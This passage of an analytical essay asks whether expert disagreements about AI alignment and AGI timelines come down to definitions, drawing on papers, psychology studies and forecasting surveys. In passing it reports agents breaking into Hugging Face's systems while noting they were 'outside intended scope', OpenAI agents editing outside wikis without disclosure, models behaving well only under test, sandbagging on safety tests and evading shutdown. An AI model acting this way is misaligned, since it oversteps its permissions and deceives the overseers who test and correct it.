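| It doesn't worsen harmful social trends | No, if landlords are increasingly doing this |
| It doesn't pursue a takeover | Yes |

The system is aimable by the landlord but not by the company. Christiano's answer also depends on who counts as the operator. If the operator is the company, and the system knew the company's rules, it was not trying to do what its operator wanted.

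Two people could disagree about whether the system is aligned and still agree about everything it did and how bad it was. Someone who uses Christiano's definition can call the system aligned without defending the letters, and can still want the company to make it refuse. If both people stopped using the word "aligned", they might have nothing left to disagree about.

Others would. One person might say that a tool should obey its owner and that the courts should deal with bad landlords. Another might reply that the courts never hear about most of the frightening letters landlords send. They disagree about who is responsible for preventing harm and how well the courts work, and they can say so without using the word "aligned".

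### "Alignment is nearly solved"

Suppose two researchers, Ines and Viktor, disagree about whether alignment is nearly solved. Ines says it is, meaning that current chatbots nearly always do what users ask and refuse dangerous requests. Viktor says it isn't, but he has a much more demanding standard in mind, such as the one Carlsmith gives in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* Carlsmith says people will have solved the problem when they have built superintelligent agents, can safely use those agents' main abilities, have gained the main benefits and have not lost control.

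So far Viktor and Ines may not disagree. Viktor can accept what Ines says about chatbots, and Ines can accept that nobody has done what Carlsmith describes. One can check whether any disagreement remains by applying the elimination test, barring "alignment" and related terms. It is best to bar "solved" too, since it is causing some of the confusion.

They may still make different forecasts:

- Ines expects today's training methods to work on much more capable systems. Viktor expects those systems to recognise tests and behave well only while people are testing them.
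- The agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems were running with reduced safeguards. Ines predicts that agents with full safeguards will not do anything similar in the next two years, and Viktor predicts that they will.
- Ines thinks that an AI which shares most human values would keep them after long reflection. Viktor thinks it would probably change them.

The prediction about agents with full safeguards is the easiest to check. The one about reflection needs more clarification, even though it avoids the barred words. The organisers of a June 2026 poll on *Robust alignment requires alignment-relevant intervention during pretraining* and similar statements had to explain afterwards what they meant by "stable under reflection". They gave the example of an AI that shares 70% of our values in 2030 and has the same values in 3030.

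Ines and Viktor could also agree on every forecast and still disagree about what to do. Suppose they both expect a system to do something seriously harmful in one conversation in a million, or a thousand in a billion. Ines might consider this acceptable for a product that helps so many people, while Viktor might not, especially if one of the thousand could be a catastrophe. They might also disagree about how much benefit people should give up to reduce the risk of losing control. Carlsmith's definition allows for this last disagreement, because people could also avoid failure without solving the problem, for example by deciding not to build the agents.

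LeCun wrote in 2023 that people had "ridiculously overblown" the size of the alignment problem and underestimated our ability to solve it. MIRI calls extinction from AI "a live possibility" and wants all AI development to stop until someone has solved the problem. LeCun and MIRI may well mean different things by "solving" alignment, but they would probably also disagree about how likely AI is to kill everyone.

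### Is alignment well defined?

Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, objects to MIRI's demand because it treats alignment as something researchers could solve once and for all. He argues that alignment is not well defined, that nobody can guarantee it in general even when it has a definite target, and that a society full of aligned systems could still go badly wrong. His criticism of the definition starts with a problem about hindsight.

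People call a system misaligned when it departs from a target, but also when its actions turn out badly. Nobody can observe an intention directly, so after a disaster an owner can always say he did not intend it. If that is enough to make the system misaligned, the term applies to almost any failure and is too broad to explain any of them. Großmann imagines an AI that invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in the year 2000. The AI might have done exactly what its owners wanted, but if transformers later caused great harm, people judging by results would have to say it had been misaligned all along.

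He therefore says that one must set the target before knowing the outcome, much as a court in a negligence case asks what a person could have known at the time. This seems right, and anyone who tests a model can do this by writing down, before the test, what the model should do.

The target doesn't always have to be in writing, though. In a message Großmann quotes, one of the agents in the Hugging Face attack wrote during the attack that it was "outside intended scope" but that the task was impossible and "peers doing it". This is evidence that the limit was clear enough at the time, and that OpenAI did not invent it afterwards to explain an embarrassing result.

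Großmann also argues that human values vary between people, conflict with one another and change over time. AI systems may help to change them. For example, if millions of people get used to letting chatbots make decisions, they may come to approve of it, and the chatbots will then score better by a standard they helped to shift. He adds that it is hard to know what will serve a given set of values. Helping a drug company study how two proteins bind might seem harmless, but a new pathogen could later turn out to rely on much the same reaction.

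These are good reasons to distrust the phrase "aligned with human values", but they do not show that alignment with a stated target is ill defined. People disagree about laws too. Laws conflict, and legislatures change them, sometimes at the request of the companies they regulate. "Law-abiding" still has a clear enough meaning if the country and date are specified. Großmann more or less accepts this, since he allows that developers can achieve narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions. His claim that alignment is not solvable concerns general guarantees for systems in an open-ended world. Someone who calls alignment solvable, meaning that developers can make systems safe enough for most uses, may not be contradicting him.

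*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) also starts from the missing target but draws a more practical conclusion. LaCroix would ask whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and with what tradeoffs. A system can fail people because its formal objective is wrong, because they can't see what it is doing, or because it serves one group to the detriment of another. LaCroix infers that engineers can't solve the problem by themselves and that institutions will have to keep managing it. The landlord's letters support this, since making the system better at following instructions would not have helped the tenants.

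### Working without a definition

Researchers don't need an agreed definition of alignment to study particular failures. The people who watched the boat go round in circles could see that it was not finishing the race, whatever they thought about human values. Researchers can also test whether a model gives different answers when it has been told that developers will use those answers to train it. Großmann himself says that much alignment research gives useful insight into how models fail.

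Jha and colleagues say that without distinctions like theirs, researchers could not state questions about trade-offs between the ideals. One of their own examples suggests otherwise. They ask whether a model that knows more about its situation also becomes better at deliberately underperforming on safety tests. Someone could ask and answer that question without knowing about the three ideals. The distinctions are more useful for explaining why the answer matters and to whom.

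A general definition becomes harder to avoid when someone wants to draw an overall conclusion from separate results. A team can show that it has reduced five kinds of failure, but to call its model "aligned" it also has to claim that no other kind matters. Jha and colleagues recommend narrower terms for research on current systems, such as "preference alignment" for work on whether a model's apparent preferences are desirable. A reader who doubts that machines will ever take over could then assess an experiment without first settling that question.

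### What depends on the word

A foundation that offers money for "alignment research" may receive one proposal to make chatbots more accurate, one to reduce racial bias in face recognition and one to stop future machines from deceiving their makers. Unless the foundation says which of these it wants, whoever reads the applications will decide. Roko argues that the present vocabulary already favours aimability, because researchers can publish measurable improvements in it, whereas the study of goals has no usual name. That is plausible, but Roko gives no figures for funding or publications. Großmann wants more money spent on making institutions resilient, and fears that people will put this off while they wait for a solution to alignment.

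In peer review, a specialist in social harms may have to judge a paper on deceptive superintelligence, or the reverse. Jha and colleagues want conferences to divide alignment into subfields with separate pools of reviewers. They cite a 2025 study by Roytburg and Miller, which found that researchers in AI ethics and AI safety mostly cite their own side. Separate pools would probably produce better-informed reviews, but they would also make each side less likely to hear the other's objections, some of which are about facts.

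Regulators have a similar difficulty. Jha and colleagues point out that the European Union's AI Act refers to "alignment with human intent" without distinguishing the ideals. An auditor could therefore check a model for demographic bias when the regulator was worried that the model could copy itself to other computers.

The terms "aligned" and "misaligned" may both mislead the public. Roko says that when people hear "aligned" they just hear "good". A customer might therefore expect an aligned assistant to look after them, when the company means only that it follows the company's instructions. "Misaligned" can make a system sound worse than it is. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* warns that many alarming examples come from staged experiments, in which researchers give a model conflicting instructions or threaten to shut it down.

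The definition of "misaligned" may soon affect what the public learns about AI agents' behaviour. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers found roughly 17,000 posts on a German software wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI acknowledged in September that its agents had written to outside websites and that it had not told the public. It promised a framework for reporting "misaligned" behaviour. The company would have to report the wiki posts if the framework covers anything agents do without permission, but could leave them out if it covers only behaviour that does serious harm, because hardly anyone used the wiki.

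## How much disagreement remains when definitions are fixed

To test whether expert disagreements reduce to differences in definition, one needs to know how often people mean different things by the same word and how much they still disagree when they mean the same thing. Psychologists have long studied the first question. There is less evidence on the second, and most of it comes from forecasting.

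### Is a finch more like a whale or a penguin?

In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* (2023), Marti, Wu and colleagues tried to count how many versions of a common concept exist in a population. They gave half of their 1,799 American participants a list of ten animals and the other half a list of ten politicians. Each person got one target from the list, such as "finch", and said which of two other items was more similar to it, for all 36 possible pairs of the other nine. Participants saw each pair twice and gave the same answer 88% of the time, so they weren't just guessing.

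The researchers then sorted the people who had judged the same target into clusters and treated each cluster as one version of the concept. Their statistical model favors a small number of clusters, but also favors clusters whose members answer alike, allowing for some inconsistency. With about a hundred people per target, they found 5 to 13 versions of each animal concept and 9 to 19 of each politician.

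A larger sample would probably contain more versions. To estimate how many, the researchers borrowed a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species they have missed. In its basic form, the estimate is

S + (n − 1)/n × f<sub>1</sub>²/(2f<sub>2</sub>)

where S is the number of clusters found, n is the number of people, f<sub>1</sub> is the number of clusters with one member and f<sub>2</sub> is the number with two. Many one-member clusters suggest that there are others still to find. For example, if 90 people fall into 10 clusters, of which four have one member and two have two, the estimate is 10 + 89/90 × 16/4, or about 14. Marti and colleagues used a refined version of this formula and concluded that even common nouns have at least ten to thirty variants.

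They also asked participants to guess how many people out of 100 would agree with each answer. The guesses stayed at around two-thirds whether the true figure was 10% or 70%, and rose only when nearly everyone agreed. Even people whose answer almost nobody shared usually thought they were in the majority. In a second experiment, 1,000 other people answered yes-or-no questions such as whether a finch is smart, and the model produced similar numbers of clusters.

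Probably not all of these clusters are differences in meaning. Two people can disagree about what a finch most resembles and still apply "finch" to exactly the same birds. The politicians are an even clearer case, because people who disagree about whether Donald Trump is interesting are still talking about the same man. Marti and colleagues acknowledge that some of the variation might come from words like "interesting" rather than from the names.

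Anyone who wants to measure meaning faces the problem that a sentence alone doesn't show whether the speaker is wrong about the facts or is using words differently. Abend (2008), in *The Meaning of 'Theory'*, imagines that someone called Jones says it never snows in Chicago in January. Jones may be wrong about the weather, may have confused "never" with "often", or may be thinking of a small town in South America also called Chicago.

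The finding about overconfidence is more useful because it doesn't depend on whether the clusters represent different meanings. Knoll argued that philosophers choose their words carefully and would probably notice an ambiguity, but if experts are like the participants in this study, they may assume that others share their understanding of a word and never check. The participants were ordinary Americans judging everyday words, though, and nobody has shown that specialists overestimate agreement about their technical terms to the same degree.

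### Tidy people and traditional people

Psychologists measure a trait with a scale, a set of statements such as "I follow a schedule" that people rate as true or false of themselves. The jingle fallacy is assuming that two scales measure the same trait because they have the same name, and the jangle fallacy is assuming that they measure different traits because they have different names. The name "orderliness" can lead to the jingle fallacy, because one questionnaire's orderliness scale asks whether people leave a mess in their room, while another's asks whether they dislike routine.

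One psychologist could report that orderly people cope badly with a new job and another that they cope well, and both could be right if they measured orderliness or coping differently. They could check by reading each other's questionnaires.

Wulff and Mata (2025), in *Semantic embeddings reveal and address taxonomic incommensurability in psychological measurement*, searched a public collection of 459 personality scales for both errors: scales with similar names but different statements, and scales with different names but similar statements. To compare the scales, they used a language model to turn each statement and trait name into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings got similar lists.

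To decide which pairs of scales count as similar, Wulff and Mata assumed that the scales cover between 5 and 100 distinct traits. With 100 equally common traits, about 1% of pairs would measure the same trait, so they treated the most similar 1% as the same. With five, about 80% of pairs would measure different traits, so they treated the least similar 80% as different.

They found 340 candidate jingles and 164 candidate jangles, 504 in all, though the paper elsewhere gives the total as 540. The counts depend heavily on the cut-offs, which they call arbitrary but principled, but the ratio of jingles to jangles was similar whichever cut-offs they tried. Only about 20 of the 340 jingles involved the same trait name in two questionnaires. The others involved similar names, such as "friendliness" and "amiability".

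The candidates are about half of one per cent of the 105,111 possible pairs among the 459 scales. This percentage understates the problem, because nobody would confuse the scales in most pairs, such as one for anger and one for tidiness. Of the 277 trait names, 129 appeared in at least one candidate jingle.

Many of the jangles arise because the scales share statements. A "conscientiousness" scale and an "organization" scale had seven statements in common. Two groups of researchers using these scales might think they had discovered different things about different traits when they had found the same thing twice. *Beyond redundancy* (2026) points out that psychologists have paid more attention to jangles than to jingles, partly because their standard statistical tools are good at detecting duplicates. This is unfortunate for the claim that disagreements reduce to definitions, because jingles,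 not jangles, make people seem to disagree.

The method's obvious weakness is that it compares wording. Wulff and Mata (2025), in *Escaping the Jingle-Jangle Jungle*, note that feeling stressed and having a lot of the stress hormone cortisol may be different things even if people describe them in similar words. *What are we really measuring?* (2026) makes the deeper objection that people may answer two statements alike *because* the wording is similar, so even the questionnaire data against which Wulff and Mata checked their model may partly reflect vocabulary. Wulff and Mata's candidates are best treated as a list of scales for experts to examine. Their study didn't look at how many disputes between psychologists had come from such confusions.

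### Seven senses of "theory"

Sociologists often reject papers for being "atheoretical", and Abend finds that they use "theory" in at least seven senses:

1. a general proposition about how two or more variables are related
2. an explanation of a particular event or phenomenon
3. an interpretation of what some part of social life means
4. the study of classic authors such as Marx, Weber and Durkheim
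5. an overall way of looking at the world
6. an account with an explicit moral or political aim, as in "critical theory"
7. the study of certain standing problems, such as how individual actions are related to social structures

Suppose a sociologist explains why two social movements arose in Buenos Aires during the revolution of 1810. She has a theory if the word means an explanation of particular events. A reviewer who uses the word to mean a general claim may still call the paper atheoretical, because it draws no conclusion about social movements in general. They can agree about everything in the paper and differ only in what they mean by "theory".

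Abend thinks something like this lies behind many of sociology's long-running arguments about what makes a good theory, but he doesn't think renaming would end them. He imagines a tyrant who bans the word "theory" and makes sociologists say "gavagai" for a dialogue with classic texts, "ravagai" for constructing if-then propositions and "savagai" for developing vocabularies to describe society. They would misunderstand each other less but still have to decide whether gavagai is useful, how much of it the discipline needs and what makes a ravagai true.

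This is close to Chalmers's method of replacing one disputed word with several new ones, and it suggests that the reviewer and the author may have a real disagreement too. They can drop the word "theory" and still argue about whether a journal should publish explanations of single events. Abend's list is good evidence that sociologists use the word in different ways, but it isn't a count of their disputes, and he says that most of the underlying problems would remain if the definitions were fixed.

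### Seventy definitions of intelligence

In 2007, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter collected about seventy definitions of intelligence from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers. People often cite the number as a sign that the field is arguing about words. Aguilera Briones mentions it when arguing that experts have no shared idea of what "AGI" refers to.

The number of definitions of a term is poor evidence of how much experts disagree. Legg and Hutter collected seventy definitions of intelligence, but they thought many of them shared features, such as success at achieving goals and the ability to adapt to new surroundings, and they combined these features into their own definition. Definitions with different wording can also pick out the same things, as "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" do. And the writer of a dictionary entry and a psychologist designing an exam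 may define a term differently without ever having disagreed about anything. Seventy definitions make 2,415 pairs, and the list doesn't show how many of those pairs correspond to a dispute.

Aguilera Briones has a better example, because it involves people who actually disagreed and some evidence of what they agreed on. In 2023, a team at Microsoft claimed to have seen "sparks" of AGI in an early version of GPT-4. Critics largely accepted what the model had done but denied that it was general intelligence. We would still need to know whether the two sides expected the same performance on tasks the team had not tried.

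### Disputes that last for decades

People also often take a dispute's persistence as a sign that it is verbal. Hume complained that philosophy contained "little more than endless Disputes", and many philosophers have since concluded that such disputes must rest on a misunderstanding. In *What is the Point of Persistent Disputes?*, Billon and Vellozzo (2022) set out the best argument they can find for this conclusion and then reject it.

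They call a dispute persistent only if the relevant empirical evidence has stayed much the same for long enough that everyone has been able to share it and assess the arguments. This excludes disputes that last because new experiments keep arriving, which are easy to explain. Competent parties should by then have discovered who is right. Since they haven't, the best explanation seems to be that arguing can't settle the matter.

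Even if this argument worked, it wouldn't show that the dispute was verbal. Billon and Vellozzo list three other ways the dispute might be pointless. Both parties might be right relative to their own standards, as perhaps when they argue about whether spinach is tasty. Neither might be right, because the disputed sentence is meaningless or rests on a mistake. Or one might be right but unable to convince the other by argument, as when a believer relies on a private religious experience.

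Billon and Vellozzo also have a counterexample to the argument itself. From the eighteenth century to the early twentieth, mathematicians argued about two claims:

1. A function can fail to be continuous at only finitely many points.
2. If a function is continuous, it can lack a derivative at only finitely many points.

Roughly, a continuous function has no jumps, and a function has a derivative at a point if its graph has a definite slope there. In 1829 Dirichlet described a function that takes one value at every fraction and a different value at all other numbers, so it is continuous nowhere. In 1872 Karl Weierstrass presented a function that is continuous everywhere but has no derivative at any point. Some mathematicians denied that such "monsters" were genuine functions.

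Some mathematicians used the word "function" for what a formula expresses, some for a curve that one could draw freehand, and some for any rule that pairs each number with another. Billon and Vellozzo argue that the resulting dispute was not merely verbal, because many mathematicians could distinguish these meanings by 1870 and went on arguing. Poincaré and Lebesgue still resisted the broadest meaning in the first years of the twentieth century. The argument ended because that meaning proved extremely fruitful in set theory, not because mathematicians adopted new names.

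Billon and Vellozzo think the mathematicians were arguing about which understanding of a function was best. Such an argument can last decades because nobody can see in advance everything that follows from a definition, and one that looks useless may later prove the most productive.

They are right that the dispute had a point, but their first reason is weaker than they suggest. People can argue over a word while knowing that it has two meanings, as the astronomers did with "planet", so the fact that the mathematicians kept arguing after 1870 shows only that they had not misunderstood each other. The mathematics provides better evidence. Weierstrass defined his function as an infinite sum of cosine waves, so he had a formula for it. A mathematician who thought that functions were whatever formulas express, and who allowed infinite sums, therefore had to give up the second claim without changing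 definitions. The dispute, which lasted most of a century, was at most partly verbal.

### Forecasting a catastrophe

Forecasting tournaments come closer to measuring the disagreement that remains, since everyone has to answer the same question in the same words. In the summer of 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran one on threats to humanity and found large disagreements between specialists and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events. Its researchers then organised an adversarial collaboration on the risk from AI, in which people who disagree work together to find out why.

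The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports on a project with 22 participants. Eleven were specialists worried about AI, and the other eleven, mostly superforecasters, were sceptical. During April and May 2023 they read background material and argued with one another online and on calls. The median specialist spent 31 hours on the project and the median superforecaster 80.

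The main question was how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The organisers defined "existential catastrophe" precisely, as human extinction or a collapse that keeps the population below one million, or the world economy below a trillion dollars a year, for at least a million years.

| Median forecast | Concerned group | Sceptical group |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, before the discussions | 25% | 0.1% |
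| The same, after the discussions | 20% | 0.12% |
| AI outperforms people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| AI causes extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

The two groups had the same definition and much the same information, but at the end the concerned group's estimate was still more than 160 times the sceptics'. They disagreed about what would happen after very capable AI arrived, not about whether it would arrive this century. Many sceptics expected slower change and more time for people to respond.

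The participants also looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would bring the groups closer together. For each question, they estimated how likely the answer was to be yes and how each answer would change their forecast of catastrophe. One of the best questions was whether independent evaluators would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers calculated that learning the answer would narrow the twenty-point gap between the groups by about one percentage point.

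Even this question was somewhat ambiguous. At least one reader of the report could not tell whether a system would qualify if its copies restarted one another when somebody switched one off, or whether it would have to break into secure computing clusters. But no interpretation of the question would account for most of the gap, since the 5% already includes the effect of learning the answer.

The journalist Dylan Matthews infers that neither unequal information nor a lack of exposure to other views caused the disagreement, since the groups' estimates would otherwise have moved more. He is probably right, though two months may be too short for people to give up a view they have held for years. A peer-reviewed journal later published the study as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025).

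The thousand-year forecasts show how a verbal element could enter all the same. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) emphasises that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe on that timescale. If two participants argued about whether "AI is a grave danger to humanity", one might be thinking of extinction by 2100 and the other of any disaster in the next millennium. Fixing the question at a thousand years would leave them ten percentage points apart, while fixing it at 2100 would leave them twenty points apart, with one of them close to zero. (The longer question also covers milder disasters, so one can't tell how much of the change comes from the extra time.)

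The study is strong evidence that this disagreement is substantive. It provides little evidence of how common such disagreements are, because the organisers chose 22 people they already knew disagreed.

### Dates for AGI

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive can be used to compare the effect of changing the definition with the spread of opinion under a single definition. In July 2026, the median forecast on the forecasting site Metaculus was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and about four years later, October 2032, for the "first general AI system", a more demanding definition that also requires, among other things, assembling a model car from instructions. About 1,800 people had answered the first question and 1,900 the second.

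*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a June 2026 report from the Forecasting Research Institute, used an even stricter definition, which required an AGI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If that happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

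The definition may not explain the gap of roughly eighteen years between 2032 and 2050, because the two sets of forecasters are different people, and those on Metaculus might have given an earlier date under the institute's definition too. The gap of only three years between the experts' and superforecasters' medians doesn't show that they nearly agree, because a median can hide individual forecasts as far apart as 2030 and 2090.

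In its 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the research group AI Impacts assigned definitions at random, so that differences between the groups' answers were unlikely to come from differences between the people in them. It asked some researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when machines would be able to do the same for every *occupation*.

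| | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 50% chance by, in the 2022 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task | 2027 | 2047 | 2060 |
| Every occupation | 2037 | 2116 | 2164 |

The 50% date was 2047 under one wording and 2116 under the other, a difference of 69 years. This seems to be strong evidence for the reduction claim, because two people who give those dates might disagree only about definitions.

An occupation consists of tasks, so if machines can do every task, they should be able to do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks. It is much later, so the researchers were probably not just working out what each definition implied. Those who got the question about occupations had first answered questions about particular jobs, including surgeon and AI researcher, which may have reminded them of everything that is hard to automate. They may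 also have pictured employers replacing their staff, although the question was only whether machines could do the work.

The format of the question also affects the answers. Some respondents named the year by which the chance would reach 50%, and others gave the chance for a particular year. People asked for a chance tend to give answers that imply later dates, even when the definition is identical, so this framing effect can't come from differences in what "every task" means. Format may also be a problem in the institute's other surveys. One asked experts to choose between a slow, a moderate and a rapid scenario for AI by the end of 2030, with no option for "none of these", so people with quite different expectations might have given the same answer.

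Opinion also varies widely among people given the same definition. When AI Impacts researchers and colleagues ran an earlier version of the survey in 2016, respondents from Asia expected machines to be able to do every task in 30 years, and respondents from North America expected it in 74. This 44-year gap was smaller than the 77-year gap between the two definitions in that survey. Forecasts also changed between surveys that used the same definition. The 2023 date for "every task" was 13 years earlier than the 2022 date.

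A better test would ask the same people for a date under each definition, and also ask which definition they normally use. Suppose that Lena and Omar give these answers:

| | AGI means passing a set of tests | AGI means being able to do most jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Lena | 2029 | 2045 |
| Omar | 2033 | 2060 |

How much of Lena and Omar's disagreement comes from the word depends on which definition they both adopt. If Lena normally has the tests in mind and Omar the jobs, she says 2029 and he says 2060, a gap of 31 years. If they both adopt her definition, the gap shrinks to 4 years, so the definitions explain 27 of the 31 years, or 87%. If they both adopt his, the gap is 15 years, and the definitions explain 52%.

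If Lena defines AGI by the jobs and Omar defines it by the tests, she says 2045 and he says 2033, so he seems to expect AGI 12 years sooner than she does. If he adopted her definition, he would say 2060, and the gap would widen to 15 years, with his date now the later one. His date would also be later than hers if they both used the tests.
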